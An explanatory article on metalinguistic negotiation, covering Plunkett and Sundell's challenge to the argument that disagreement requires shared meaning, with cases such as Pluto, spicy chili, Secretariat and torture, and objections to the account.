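# Metalinguistic negotiation: when disputes are about how a word should be used

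## Does disagreement require shared meaning?

A metalinguistic negotiation is a dispute in which people seem to be arguing about a thing but are really arguing about how to use a word. Each person advocates a usage by using the word that way, often without discussing what it means. In *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, David Plunkett and Tim Sundell (2013) named the phenomenon and argued that it is widespread, including in disputes over moral words. They were challenging an old argument in moral philosophy that if two people disagree, they must mean the same thing by their words.

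In 2006 the International Astronomical Union redefined "planet" so that a planet must clear its orbital neighborhood, meaning that it must be much larger than anything else in its orbit. Pluto no longer qualified. In *Verbal Disagreement and Semantic Plans*, Alexander Kocurek imagines Yahya, who says that Pluto is a planet, and Nadia, who says that it isn't and cites the new definition. Yahya replies that he doesn't care about the definition and that Pluto is still a planet to him. Kocurek then supposes that the two are gods who know everything about Pluto and about how English speakers use "planet". They can still go on arguing, even though they agree on all of these facts.

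Plunkett and Sundell reject the assumption that people who really disagree must share the meanings of the words they argue with. Two opposing views of the dispute over "planet" rest on this assumption. One is that the speakers don't disagree, because each means something different by "planet" and both speak the truth. The other is that they plainly do disagree, and so must mean the same thing by the word.

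### Some distinctions

Plunkett and Sundell use *dispute* to mean an exchange in words that appears to express a disagreement. A *disagreement* is a rational conflict between what two people accept, whether or not they ever speak to each other. David Lewis disagreed with Hegel about philosophical method, though Hegel died more than a century before Lewis was born, and people can disagree with their own past selves. How people express their conflicting attitudes in words is a separate question.

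We *use* a word when we talk about the world with it, as in "Pluto is a planet", and *mention* it when we talk about the word itself, as in "'Planet' has six letters". Miranda Vilchis (2021), in *More than merely verbal disputes*, distinguishes both the kangaroo and the word "kangaroo" from the concept of a kangaroo, which the word expresses. People can switch between the three without noticing. Yahya and Nadia use "planet" in their argument, and the puzzle is whether they are nonetheless arguing about the word.

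Speakers also often convey more than their sentences literally say. Suppose a teacher says that Sally was able to solve the last problem on the test. The sentence literally says that Sally had the ability to solve it, but in many settings the teacher also conveys that she did. Philosophers of language assign the literal content to semantics and the rest to pragmatics. Plunkett and Sundell call a dispute *canonical* when the literal contents of what the two speakers say conflict.

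The philosopher David Kaplan divided literal meaning into a word's *character*, its standing meaning across contexts, and its *content*, what it picks out in one context. The character of "tall" is roughly "having a height above the threshold that the context supplies", so its content varies with the threshold. In *Verbal Disputes*, David Chalmers (2011) describes one person who calls Michael Jordan tall, meaning tall for an academic, and another who denies it, meaning tall for a basketball player. They use "tall" with the same character but different contents, so they mean the same thing in one sense but not in the other. Anyone who argues from sameness of meaning has to keep track of which sense is at issue.

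### The argument from disagreement

The best-known version of the argument comes from the English moral philosopher R. M. Hare, in *The Language of Morals* (1952). A missionary lands on an island of cannibals and finds that they, like him, use "good" as a general word of praise for people and actions. He applies it to the meek and gentle. They apply it to the bold and burly who collect more scalps than average. (Plunkett and Sundell retell the case because of its influence and disown its stereotypes.)

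If the meaning of "good" depended on what people apply it to, or on what causes them to apply it, the missionary's word would mean, among other things, "doing no murder", and the islanders' word would mean something closer to "productive of maximum scalps". An islander who called scalp-collecting good and a missionary who denied it could both be right, and they would have nothing to disagree about. Hare took this to be plainly false. They do disagree, so they must mean the same thing by "good". Since they differ so widely over which people are good, the shared meaning can hardly be a description of good people, and Hare located it in the act of commending. His view was a form of non-cognitivism, on which the meaning of "good" lies in the desire-like attitude speakers express with it.

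Without the scalps, the reasoning goes like this:

1. One speaker says "x is good", another says "no, x is not good", and the exchange expresses a genuine disagreement.
2. The best explanation is that the dispute is canonical: the literal contents of the two sentences conflict.
3. If the speakers meant different things by "good", those contents would very probably not conflict.
4. So the speakers mean the same thing by "good".
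5. So any theory on which they mean different things is false.

Step 3 doesn't always hold. If one person says that John is not tall, meaning tall for a philosopher, and another says that he is, meaning tall for a basketball player, they mean different things by "tall" but still contradict each other. Plunkett and Sundell raise this exception but set it aside and grant the step. They instead dispute step 2, which people who argue this way may not even state.

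Four decades after Hare, Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons used the same reasoning against a subtler view in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step* (1996). Philosophers such as Richard Boyd and David Brink held that there are moral facts, largely independent of what anyone thinks, and that these facts belong to the natural world that science investigates. Boyd proposed that moral words, like "water" or "gold", refer to whatever natural property causally regulates people's use of them, and that nobody needs to be able to define that property. This seemed to explain how disagreement is possible. Two people with very different ideas about electrons can still argue about them, provided that electrons regulate how both people use the word, and the same would be true of goodness.

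The counterexample, Moral Twin Earth, adapts Hilary Putnam's story of a Twin Earth where the stuff that people call "water" is a different compound, XYZ. On the usual reading, the word "water" has different meanings on the two planets, so an Earthling who says that water is H2O and a Twin Earthling who says that it isn't are not contradicting each other. Suppose that the property regulating "good" and "right" on Earth is one that figures in a consequentialist theory, which judges acts by their results. On Moral Twin Earth people have the same-sounding words, but the regulating property figures in a deontological theory, which judges acts by duties and prohibitions. On Boyd's account, the moral words of the two planets then differ in meaning just as the two words "water" do. *Moral Kombat*, a later paper on the argument, represents this as one speaker asserting P and the other asserting not-Q,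 so that they are not really disagreeing.

That seems wrong. In their 1996 paper, Horgan and Timmons describe a close variant with Martians and ask what would happen if the two peoples met, learned each other's languages and began to deal with one another. Surely each would translate the other's moral words into its own and argue about morality. They call a theory that denies this chauvinistic, because it ties a word's meaning too tightly to how one group uses it. They don't object to relativity of meaning in general. If Jones calls the national president a crook and Smith denies it, but they mean the presidents of different nations, both may be right and no theory needs to explain away a conflict. They object to treating moral disagreements the same way.

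The problem also arises without aliens. Horgan and Timmons quote Putnam on his disagreement with Robert Nozick, who, as Putnam describes him, thought all government spending on welfare morally impermissible. If no amount of further reflection would bring the two to agree, because their basic moral standards differ, then the causal theory seems to imply that they speak different moral languages and cannot disagree about welfare at all. This case is arguably more damaging than the one about aliens, because it is much easier to distrust intuitions about aliens than to believe that two colleagues who have argued for years never disagreed.

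According to *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, many philosophers consider the Moral Twin Earth objection fatal to any naturalist theory it applies to. *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth* (2014) discusses several critics who instead recommend accepting that the speakers on the two planets do not disagree, even if intuition suggests otherwise.

The argument is appealing because it starts from an observation anyone can make without a theory and reaches a conclusion in semantics, where uncontested data are scarce. Michael Smith called it a platitude that if A says that x is right and B says that x is not right, then A and B disagree. The argument also treats the speakers as right to think they disagree, instead of explaining the disagreement away as a confusion.

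Philosophers have used this argument to reject many theories. Smith used it against the idea that "right" refers to whatever feature of acts causes a speaker to use the word. Peter Lasersohn used it against contextualism about taste. If "fun" means "fun for the speaker", then one person's "roller coasters are fun" and another's "no, they're not" can both be true, and the two speakers don't contradict each other. The argument was used earlier against subjectivism, on which "good" means roughly "I approve of it". A. J. Ayer, drawing on G. E. Moore, imagined one man who calls thrift a virtue and another who calls it a vice. For a subjectivist, the first reports that he approves of thrift and the second that he doesn't, and both reports could be true.

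Ayer's own theory, emotivism, faced the same objection. He kept the assumption that disagreement requires shared meaning and concluded that people never really dispute about questions of value, though he admitted that this sounded paradoxical.

### Talking past each other

Outside ethics, Ayer's solution is often sensible. In Kocurek's example, Monet says that Bancroft went to the bank this morning, meaning a financial bank. Riviera denies it, thinking of a riverbank. Once they clarify what each meant by "bank", they have nothing left to argue about. Philosophers call such a dispute merely verbal. According to Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, the usual advice is to declare the dispute over.

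Most cases are less obvious than "bank", so a test helps. Chalmers counts a dispute over a sentence as verbal when the parties disagree about the meaning of a word in it and the dispute arises wholly because of that disagreement. Meanings are hard to state, but his test, the method of elimination, doesn't require stating them. The parties stop using the disputed word and look for a sentence without it over which they still disagree. This disagreement must be part of the original one and must not itself be verbal. If they find such a sentence, the original dispute was not wholly verbal, and if they can't, it was, with one exception.

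The classic everyday case comes from William James in 1907. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving, so that the trunk stays between them and they always face each other through it. People disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel. The test is to bar "go round" and its synonyms and see whether any disagreement remains. Both sides agree that the man was first to the north of the squirrel, then to the east, the south and the west. They also agree that he was not first in front of it, then at its right side, then behind it, then at its left. No one can produce a further sentence about the man, the tree or the squirrel that one side accepts and the other rejects, so the dispute counts as verbal. If one party had thought that the animal was a mouse, that disagreement would have survived the ban. The test therefore classifies disputes between particular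 people, and a dispute over the same sentence can be verbal for one pair and substantive for another.

Chalmers uses a variant of the squirrel case to challenge the idea that shared meaning guarantees real disagreement. In this variant, both parties intend "go round" to mean whatever it means in their community, where it has one settled meaning. According to externalism, what a word means depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. If externalism is true, the two parties now mean the same thing and literally contradict each other, yet their dispute is as pointless as before.

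Chalmers calls the exception to this test vocabulary exhaustion, and it bears on Hare's island. In a language with a single moral word, barring that word could leave people unable to state a real moral disagreement. If we bar "good" in English, the missionary can still say that nobody ought to kill for scalps. If we also bar "ought", "right" and every other moral word, he may run out of ways to object, but that would not be evidence that he had come to agree. Chalmers thinks such exceptions are rare and arise only with words for especially primitive concepts.

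"Planet" is hardly one of those, so the test should work on Yahya and Nadia. When they can't use the word, they agree about Pluto's size, orbit and neighbors. They may still disagree about whether astronomers should use their terms in the way most useful to science, or whether traditions deserve respect. Chalmers notices that such disagreements can remain and stipulates that they don't count, because they bear on Pluto only through a disagreement about the word "planet". That's reasonable for someone who wants to know whether the two disagree about the solar system, but it means a dispute can fail the test while the parties have a real disagreement about how to use a word.

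Chalmers says such disagreements can be serious. If a community counts an act as "torture" or "terrorism", that may greatly change people's attitudes toward it, and what counts as "marriage" or "murder" can change lives. He calls a dispute "merely verbal" only when nothing important depends on the word. To infer that people don't disagree because their dispute is verbal, we must also assume that neither of them has a view about how people should use the word. That assumption is false for Yahya, whom Kocurek imagines at pro-Pluto protests.

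The American philosopher Charles Stevenson came close to this idea in "Persuasive Definitions" (1938), a year after he used the argument from disagreement against subjectivism. He held that evaluative words carry both descriptive criteria and an emotive charge, and that in many seemingly ordinary disputes the speakers are pressing each other to attach that charge to different criteria. Someone who insists that real courage is admitting a mistake, for instance, still uses "courage" as praise but applies it to different conduct. Plunkett and Sundell credit Stevenson with seeing something important, but they make no emotivist assumption about what goes into the meaning of evaluative words. They also hold that speakers dispute many aspects of meaning besides which criteria go with which feelings, including the threshold for a word like "tall".

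## How a dispute can be about the use of a word

The argument from disagreement infers a fact about two people's words from the fact that they disagree. Plunkett and Sundell begin by separating the two facts. On their principle, if two people disagree, then each accepts something different, and nobody could rationally meet the demands of accepting both. These are often contradictory beliefs, but they can also be plans or desires. For example, Damien once wanted to be an astronaut and now wants to be a philosopher, so in this sense he disagrees with his past self. The principle has to be this broad because non-cognitivists such as Hare, who understand moral judgments as something like desires, also use the argument from disagreement.

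The principle doesn't mention sentences, so it leaves open which part of what two people convey carries their disagreement.

### Disagreeing without a literal contradiction

One person says that a helium nucleus has one proton. Another says no, it has two. They plainly disagree. But on a well-known theory that goes back to the philosopher Paul Grice, number words literally set only a minimum, so someone with ten cats says something true if he says he has three. Hearers infer "exactly three" because they expect a helpful speaker who knew of more to mention them. On this theory, the first person literally says that the nucleus has at least one proton, and the second that it has at least two. Both are right, since it has exactly two. The conflict is in what they convey, because the first person implies that it has exactly one and the second that it has exactly two.

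Some linguists reject this theory and think that "exactly" is part of the literal meaning. Plunkett and Sundell therefore give a second example. One person says that Sally was able to solve the last problem on the test, and conveys that she solved it. Another replies that she quit before reaching it, which contradicts what the first person conveyed but doesn't deny that she had the ability. So two people can disagree even if neither has literally said anything false.

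This doesn't yet answer Hare, because the two speakers mean the same thing by "one", "two" and "able". Plunkett and Sundell still need a dispute in which the literal contents don't conflict *because* the speakers mean different things.

### From reporting a standard to setting one

A dispute can be about the use of a word because speakers can convey something about a word by using it, a mechanism the linguist Chris Barker described in *The Dynamics of Vagueness* (2002). In his example, a visitor at a party asks what counts as tall in the host's country. The physicist Richard Feynman is standing nearby, and the host answers that around here, Feynman is tall. The visitor can already see how tall Feynman is, so he learns instead that the local threshold for "tall" is no higher than Feynman's height. Barker calls this a metalinguistic use of "tall". If the host had said only that someone was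 six feet tall, or six inches taller than Feynman, the visitor would have learned nothing about what counts as tall.

Another guest might object that Feynman isn't tall around here. The two would then disagree about a local custom, and one of them would be wrong. *Antipositivist Arguments from Legal Thought and Talk* (Plunkett and Sundell 2014) uses an example to show how such a dispute differs from a negotiation. Don has just joined a philosophy department, where he hears that anyone who has written a book is sure to get tenure. Departments differ in what they count as a book. Don knows that Adam has published a monograph of 124 pages, Betty an extended essay of 78 pages and Charlie a collection of articles. Peggy tells him that Adam has written a book but that Betty and Charlie haven't. Don can infer that collections don't count and that the minimum length is between 79 and 124 pages. When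 Rob insists that Charlie has written a book, Don asks the head of the department, who confirms that Peggy is right.

Years later, Don and Peggy are rewriting the department's vague tenure rules. One says that Charlie wrote a book, and the other says that he didn't. They both know exactly what Charlie published. This time they can't look up the answer, because they are the ones deciding it. Their dispute is a metalinguistic negotiation, in which each uses "book" the way he or she wants the department to use it. Future tenure decisions depend on who prevails.

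### The chili

Plunkett and Sundell illustrate disputes over context-sensitive words with Oscar and Callie, who are cooking together and have both just tasted the chili. Oscar says it's spicy, and Callie says it isn't spicy at all. Suppose, using invented numbers, that both cooks know the chili's heat is 5 on a ten-point scale. "Spicy" means "hotter than the threshold that the context supplies". Oscar uses the word with a threshold of 4, and Callie uses it with a threshold of 7.

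Oscar's literal claim is true because 5 is more than 4, and Callie's is true because 5 is not more than 7. But Oscar also accepts that they should use "spicy" in a way that applies to this chili, and Callie accepts that they should not. Oscar's view requires a threshold below 5 and Callie's requires one of 5 or more, so no threshold can satisfy both. These views would clearly conflict if the cooks stated them outright, and they still conflict when the cooks convey them indirectly. Plunkett and Sundell generally treat this advocacy for a way of using a word as part of pragmatics, though they leave open exactly how it works.

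Whether a dish counts as "spicy" matters in the kitchen because cooks tend to stop adding spice once they all agree that it is. If Callie wants to add more, she has a reason to resist the label. This reason comes from how cooks behave, not from the definition of "spicy". Similarly, what counts as "cold" in a shared office can decide who gets to turn up the heating, and what counts as "rich" can decide who pays more tax.

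### From thresholds to standing meanings

"Tall" and "spicy" are easy cases, because everyone expects their thresholds to shift while their standing meaning, or character, stays the same. The philosopher Peter Ludlow heard a harder case on sports radio, where people were arguing over whether the racehorse Secretariat belonged on a list of the greatest athletes of the twentieth century. Some of them thought a horse couldn't be an athlete.

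"Athlete" has no obvious threshold for context to set. Suppose two speakers know every race Secretariat won and how fast he ran. One consistently applies "athlete" to some animals, and the other never does. Plunkett and Sundell take this as initial evidence that the speakers mean different things by the word. If they do, each says something true, and they disagree about which concept "athlete" should express. The inference from different usage to different meaning is the most contestable part of this analysis. Plunkett and Sundell accept that other factors, such as how the wider community uses the word, could in principle outweigh the evidence from the speakers' own usage.

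Alexis Burgess and Plunkett use the term *conceptual ethics* for the study of which concepts we should use and what our words should mean. Despite the name, the answers need not depend on morality. Suppose that in a biology classroom, a plant biologist says a tomato is a fruit and a chef says it isn't. Both speak truly, given what each means by "fruit". But if the things the biologist calls fruit form a more natural group than the things the chef calls fruit, the biologist's concept is objectively better for a biology class. The chef can therefore be mistaken about which concept to use there without literally saying anything false.

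Much more is at stake with "torture". Suppose one person says that waterboarding is torture, following the United Nations definition, which Plunkett and Sundell summarize as any act that inflicts severe physical or mental suffering to obtain information or to punish. Another denies it, following the US Justice Department's 2002 definition, which counted only pain as extreme as that of death, organ failure or lasting damage to a major bodily function. If the two concepts had separate names, both people could agree that waterboarding falls under the first and not the second. They would still disagree about which concept to use in moral and legal debates over the treatment of prisoners. Someone who uses "torture" in the narrower way conveys that waterboarding is, in the relevant sense, unproblematic.

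Giving the concepts separate names can also put one side at a disadvantage. People admire athletes and condemn torture, and they associate those attitudes with the words. Someone on the radio who agreed to call Secretariat an "athlete in the broad sense" would be giving him less of the esteem that goes with "athlete". That may matter little in a philosophy seminar, where people mainly want to find out what is at issue, but it may matter a lot at a political rally.

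### Moral Twin Earth

Plunkett and Sundell analyze Moral Twin Earth the same way. They suppose that "morally right" means roughly "maximizing overall utility" on Earth and roughly "in accord with the Categorical Imperative" on Moral Twin Earth. The Categorical Imperative is Kant's requirement to act only on principles that one could will as universal law. Bob, from Earth, says that lying to promote human happiness is sometimes morally right. Chris, from Moral Twin Earth, says that it never is. Given what each means, both statements may be true. But Bob and Chris can still disagree about which concept should guide how people treat one another and what they hold one another responsible for. Whatever people call "morally right" will probably guide these things, so each has a reason to want the phrase for his own concept.

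One serious worry is that Bob and Chris seem to disagree even if they never meet, and people who never meet can't negotiate over a word. Plunkett and Sundell reply that the two already have conflicting views in conceptual ethics. Bob thinks the utilitarian concept should guide people's lives, and Chris thinks the Kantian one should. Once they meet, they can also disagree about which concept "morally right" should express, and they can negotiate that.

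The reply is consistent with the principle about disagreement, but it requires Bob to have a view, perhaps a tacit one, about what role a concept should play in people's lives. In the chili example, Oscar only has to care whether they call the chili spicy. Plunkett and Sundell limit this reply to moral words and treat more basic ones, such as "ought", separately.

### The expressed disagreement and the motivating one

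Plunkett and Sundell distinguish the disagreement that people express from the one that motivates them to express it. Suppose Martha and George argue about whether Subarus are good cars because they need to choose a car to buy. Their need to choose motivates the argument, but the argument is about Subarus. In the same way, the people on the radio can be arguing about how to use "athlete" because they disagree about whether horses deserve the kind of praise that human athletes get.

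So a dispute can be about a word even if neither person cares about the word for its own sake. Don and Peggy want the right people to get tenure, and in their department, arguing about "book" is one way to argue about who should get it.

### What follows from the argument

Plunkett and Sundell conclude that metalinguistic negotiation is a plausible enough explanation to block the quick inference from "these people disagree" to "these people mean the same thing". They don't claim to have proved that Bob and Chris, or any other particular speakers, are engaged in one. Drawing that inference requires independent evidence that the dispute is canonical. But someone who has that evidence has already largely shown that the meanings are the same, and no longer needs the argument from disagreement.

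This helps several theories that philosophers have used the argument to reject. Suppose that "morally right" means "approved of by my community". People from different communities could both speak truly when one calls an act right and the other denies it, while still disagreeing about which standard to use. The theory may be false for other reasons, but their disagreement alone doesn't refute it.

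Plunkett and Sundell also make the bolder claim that metalinguistic negotiation is ubiquitous. They support it with a general picture of communication and a range of examples, but they don't measure how often people negotiate this way. Their reply to the argument from disagreement doesn't depend on this claim, since it requires only that negotiation be a plausible explanation of the disputes in question.

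### How negotiations differ

*Varieties of Metalinguistic Negotiation* (Plunkett and Sundell 2023) describes four ways in which metalinguistic negotiations can differ. Philosophers had kept returning to the same few examples, which made it easy to think that all such negotiations were alike.

People in a metalinguistic negotiation can have different motives. Two business partners deciding whether to call their chili "spicy" on their restaurant's menu want to agree, because they want the business to do well. People arguing on sports radio may have no hope of agreeing. Some people debate whether a hot dog is a sandwich just for fun, and others insist on a usage to intimidate or silence someone. So despite its name, a metalinguistic negotiation doesn't require good faith or an attempt to compromise.

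Speakers can also have different audiences in mind. On the radio, they may care more about persuading listeners than persuading each other. At the other extreme, Plunkett and Sundell imagine two linguists who can't agree on a name for the main argument of their paper. One proposes calling it "the awesome argument" for now, and they negotiate over that, knowing nobody else will ever see the label.

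Proposals about usage also vary in scope. A realtor and a couple might work out what counts as "walkable" for one house hunt, without expecting anyone else to use the word that way. Two city planners might argue over whether a patch of grass behind a dumpster is "usable open space" and expect their answer to apply to later developments in the same city. A political theorist arguing about "democracy" may want all theorists, and perhaps ordinary citizens, to adopt her usage.

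Finally, people can appeal to different kinds of norms. One person may be thinking about how we morally ought to use a word, and another about which usage would best promote knowledge. They disagree if both are trying to work out how we should use the word all things considered, but without a shared question like this they may be talking past each other, even though both are discussing how to use the word. Plunkett and Sundell are less sure how common this variation is in real conversations than they are about variation in motive, audience and scope.

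### Law, philosophy and generalizations

Courts often have to decide how to apply a vague word. If a rule bans vehicles from a park, does it ban a riding lawn mower? Is a drug trafficker who trades a gun for drugs "using" the gun? Everyone may know all the facts, and the word may have no settled meaning that decides the question. Judges and lawyers then often appeal to fairness or justice. Some philosophers conclude that what the law is depends partly on moral facts. If they are right, legal positivism, the view that the law depends only on social facts, is false. Plunkett and Sundell reply that judges and lawyers may sometimes be negotiating what a word *should* mean, and a positivist can accept that moral considerations bear on that. They don't claim that every hard case works this way.

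Plunkett applied the account to philosophy in 2015. He argued that many philosophical disputes, such as those about free will, are disagreements about which concept to use, even though the philosophers seem to be investigating what free will really is. If he is right, they also need to ask what they want the concept for.

Plunkett, Sterken and Sundell (2023), in *Generics and metalinguistic negotiation*, extend the account to generics, which are generalizations such as "ticks carry Lyme disease". That sentence seems true even though only about 1% of ticks carry the disease, while "books are paperbacks" seems false even though most books are. Rachel Sterken's explanation is that context determines how many members of the group must have the feature, which members count, and whether the feature must be in some way essential to the group.

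People can negotiate over how to use a generalization such as "Norwegians like pizza". If someone replies "No, you're thinking of Swedes", the dispute is an ordinary factual one. If someone replies that the speaker's Norwegian cousin doesn't like pizza, the two may be disagreeing about how many exceptions the generalization should allow. Someone who brings up Norwegian babies, or Norwegians with severe lactose intolerance, may be disagreeing about which people it should cover. And someone who objects that *everybody* likes pizza may think that the sentence should express something special about Norwegians. Plunkett and colleagues grant that this last person may only be rejecting the suggestion, conveyed by singling out Norwegians, that they are unusual. But in each of the last three cases, the two people could know exactly which Norwegians like pizza and still have something to argue about.

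## Objections to the account, and the replies

### Do speakers know what they are arguing about?

Critics object that the account makes speakers wrong about their own conversations to an unacceptable degree. Unlike Don and Peggy, who know that they are deciding how to use "book", people who argue about whether waterboarding is torture usually think they are arguing about waterboarding, and many would firmly deny that their dispute is about a word. In *Metalinguistic Negotiation and Speaker Error*, Plunkett and Sundell (2021) accept that their account will strike many ordinary speakers as counterintuitive.

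The philosopher Herman Cappelen adds that the account makes implausible predictions about what speakers care about and what they would accept as settling their disputes. Suppose racehorses would get better veterinary care if everyone called them athletes. That would be a reason to use the word that way, but a radio caller who thinks horses can't be athletes would hardly conclude from it that Secretariat was one. He would want to hear about horses, and perhaps about whether they understand that they are in a race.

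In *Metalinguistic Negotiation and Matters of Language* (2022), Plunkett and Sundell reply that Cappelen overlooks the difference between the disagreement people express and the other disagreements they have. People negotiating over a word can also disagree about things other than words. They often care more about those, and Plunkett and Sundell think they are right to. This explains the caller's interest in horses. It doesn't fully explain why he dismisses the point about veterinary care, which does bear on how to use the word. A better explanation is that people appeal to different norms in different negotiations. If the callers want "athlete" to pick out those who deserve a certain kind of admiration, then what a horse understands about racing is relevant, but veterinary care isn't.

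Their other reply is that speakers can negotiate over a word without realizing it. Most people have only a rough idea of what their dispute is about. They think that they really disagree, that the disagreement may be worth having, and that it ultimately concerns how to season the food or treat prisoners. Plunkett and Sundell point out that their account is consistent with all of this. Some speakers, however, insist that they are arguing about the real nature of torture. Plunkett and Sundell think that even these speakers would have reason to keep arguing if they learned otherwise, as long as they could see that something important depended on the word.

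Some critics doubt that honest speakers would keep arguing over the word. In 2021, US senators argued about whether "infrastructure" included education, health and elder care, when they could have debated the merits of the spending directly. On the critics' reading, Democrats wanted these measures to seem as urgent as roads and bridges, and Republicans wanted to avoid openly opposing popular measures. But honest people sometimes need to keep arguing over a word. Don and Peggy can't drop "book", because their tenure rules contain it.

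Abreu (2023), in *Metalinguistic Negotiation, Speaker Error, and Charity*, raises a harder problem. Suppose one person says that waterboarding is torture, and another, using a narrower definition, says that it isn't. If they mean different things by "torture", both may be speaking truly. But each thinks the other has said something false, so each has misunderstood the other and been uncharitable. If the second person then changes his mind and says that he was wrong, he has misunderstood himself as well, because his earlier statement was true given what he meant by it.

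Plunkett and Sundell could answer that he is retracting what he conveyed, namely that the narrower definition was the right one to use. This works if he says "I was wrong", but less well if he says "What I said was false." People usually know what they said, even if they have no theory of how their words express disagreement. Plunkett and Sundell mentioned Abreu's criticism in 2023 and left it for another occasion.

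Translation raises a related difficulty. A Spanish newspaper could report that two Americans argued about whether Secretariat was *un atleta*, and readers would think they knew what the argument was about. But if it was about the English word "athlete", the newspaper has described a different argument. Plunkett and Sundell's reply about Moral Twin Earth also helps here. The Americans disagree about which concept should guide people's admiration for sporting achievement, and Spanish speakers can disagree about that too. The reply doesn't help when people care only about the word. If two restaurant owners argue about whether an English menu should say "chips" or "fries", a translation that used the same Spanish word for both would leave out what they disagree about.

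### Do the speakers really mean different things?

Externalists can reject Plunkett and Sundell's description of their examples. The meaning of "athlete" may depend on the word's history, or on how the whole community uses it, and neither changes because one person on the radio applies it to a horse. In that case the speakers mean the same thing by the word, and one of them is wrong about Secretariat. Similarly, if objective features of the situation set the threshold for "spicy", Oscar and Callie share a threshold whether they intend to or not.

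Plunkett and Sundell answer that they never needed to assume that the speakers mean different things. They show that the disagreement would make sense even if the speakers did. Externalism may be true for other reasons, but the disagreement is no evidence for it. This is enough to defend their criticism of Hare.

Plunkett and Sundell also argue that externalists need metalinguistic negotiation anyway. A British and an American employee of a catering company are writing a menu. Both know that the burgers come with what Americans call french fries. The British employee says that the burgers come with chips, and the American says that they don't. Each knows how the other uses the word, so neither is confused, and it matters what the menu says. An externalist could treat this as a literal contradiction only by holding that "chips" means the same thing in both dialects, which is absurd. Plunkett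 and Sundell add that the argument over "athlete" has the same structure, and that it would be ad hoc to accept their analysis of one and reject it for the other without a close look at the cases.

The last step, from the dispute over "chips" to the one about Secretariat, is weaker. The two employees come from communities with different settled uses of "chips", whereas the people on the radio belong to the same community. An externalist who thinks communities fix meanings therefore has a principled reason to treat the cases differently. The "chips" example shows that some disputes are metalinguistic negotiations, but it doesn't show that the Secretariat dispute is one.

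"Mean" also has two senses that matter here. Kocurek imagines Greta, who is learning English and thinks that "grass" is the word for snow. When she says "Grass is white", she means in the first sense that snow is white, because that is what she has in mind. In the second sense she means that grass is white, because above all she intends to use the word as English speakers do. Externalism is most plausible for the second sense. Kocurek uses the first to explain verbal disagreement, and two people can differ in that sense even if they share a meaning in the second.

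People also differ in how far they defer to others about meaning. *From Semantic Deference to Semantic Externalism to Metasemantic Disagreement* (De Brabanter and Leclercq 2023) classifies disputes between people who hold different views, sometimes unconsciously, about what determines a word's meaning. Yahya and Nadia could be an example, since she lets astronomers decide what "planet" means and he doesn't.

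The best argument for shared meaning may come from how people correct themselves. Suppose a lawyer says that torture consists of giving prisoners candy. If his own usage settled what he meant, he would be right. Plunkett and Sundell can avoid this result because they treat usage as evidence of meaning that other factors can outweigh. But a sensible lawyer also treats his own usage as fallible. He may deny that waterboarding is torture, then change his mind when he learns about its lasting psychological effects. He will think he has learned something about torture, not that he has changed what he means by the word. He also wants a definition that other lawyers can justify from the same laws and precedents, and that holds throughout the legal system.

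This makes shared meaning a good default for "torture" and many other legal and moral words. It is less persuasive for "athlete", since people rarely need a fixed boundary between athletes and everyone else. It also doesn't support the argument from disagreement, because the evidence now comes from how people learn and correct themselves, which is the kind of independent evidence that Plunkett and Sundell asked for.

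Defenders of shared meaning also argue that the evidence from usage counts against the account. If people who apply "torture" differently mean different things by it, they probably also have different ideas of the role the concept should play in law and morality. They could then be talking past each other about that role too. One answer is that they may still have to apply the same statute. If one wants courts to count waterboarding as torture under it and the other doesn't, they can't both get their way, even if their ideas of the concept's role don't match exactly. But this answer doesn't cover Bob and Chris before they meet, when they share no statute or practice.

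### "Ought" and "not"

Plunkett and Sundell concede that genuine disagreements expressed with the most basic evaluative words may have to be canonical, and so may require shared meaning. They explain a dispute over "torture" as a disagreement about how people *should* use the word. If the disputed word is "should" itself, that explanation contains the word whose meaning is in question. If "good" is also one of these basic words, part of Hare's original argument survives.

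Defenders of the account think that even if the argument worked for basic evaluative words, it would leave out many of the words it has been used on. Lasersohn used it on "fun", which nobody takes to be a basic evaluative word. Allan Gibbard used it on "morally wrong", which by his own account combines a basic normative element with descriptive conditions for applying the phrase. Even if people must share the basic element, they could differ over the conditions. Philosophers also disagree about which words are basic. Gibbard once explained the others in terms of what is rational, Peter Railton starts from value, and Ralph Wedgwood thinks that there are several basic concepts, none prior to the rest. So an argument restricted to basic words can't establish the meaning of a word such as "good" until someone has shown that the word is basic.

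A more technical objection concerns the word "not", which people can use to reject something other than the literal content of a sentence. An example is "Maria didn't eat *some* of the cake, she ate *all* of it." The linguist Laurence Horn named this metalinguistic negation and described its typical signs. The speaker stresses the contrasting words and follows the denial with a correction. A prefix also can't replace "not", so "He's not happy, he's ecstatic" makes sense, but "He's unhappy, he's ecstatic" doesn't.

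"Secretariat is not an athlete" has none of these signs, and someone could just as well say that he is a "non-athlete". This is surprising if the speaker is objecting to how someone used a word. Plunkett and Sundell reply with Horn's own explanation. If Maria didn't eat some of the cake, she can't have eaten all of it, so the sentence contradicts itself when taken literally, and the hearer looks for another reading. "Secretariat is not an athlete; 'athlete' only applies to people" does not contradict itself, so the hearer has no reason to look for another reading.

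The same thing happens in their example about Sally. Someone who accepts that she had the ability to solve the problem, but denies that she solved it, can't convey this by saying "Sally wasn't *able* to solve it; she didn't solve it." The two halves are consistent, so hearers take the negation literally. The reply succeeds, but it also means this test can't distinguish metalinguistic negotiations from canonical disputes. Plunkett and Sundell don't think any simple test can. Whether a dispute is a metalinguistic negotiation depends on its details and on one's wider theory of how language works.

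### How ordinary people judge disagreements

Experiments can test whether ordinary people infer, as philosophers have, that if two speakers disagree, at least one of them must be incorrect. In *Moral disagreement and moral semantics*, Khoo and Knobe studied reactions to pairs of speakers, one saying that something is morally wrong and the other that it isn't. In some cases, people tended to accept that the speakers disagreed but deny that at least one of them must be incorrect.

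This evidence is a problem for anyone who treats it as common sense that real disagreement requires contradictory statements. It fits the view that the speakers mean different things, but it also fits theories on which they mean the same thing and moral truth is relative. It also doesn't show that people think such disputes are about words, so it barely affects the objection from speaker error.

People who answer that neither speaker is incorrect may be expressing tolerance of disagreement rather than a belief about meaning. Moss et al. (2025) note that people's judgments about whether moral questions have objectively true answers vary dramatically from issue to issue and with social influences. Their experiments support the idea that these judgments signal tolerance or intolerance of disagreement. In other experiments, people judged ethical claims less objective after experimenters drew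 their attention to how much society disagrees about them, and more objective when experimenters described more concretely the people they were to imagine disagreeing with.

### Does the account explain disputes about value?

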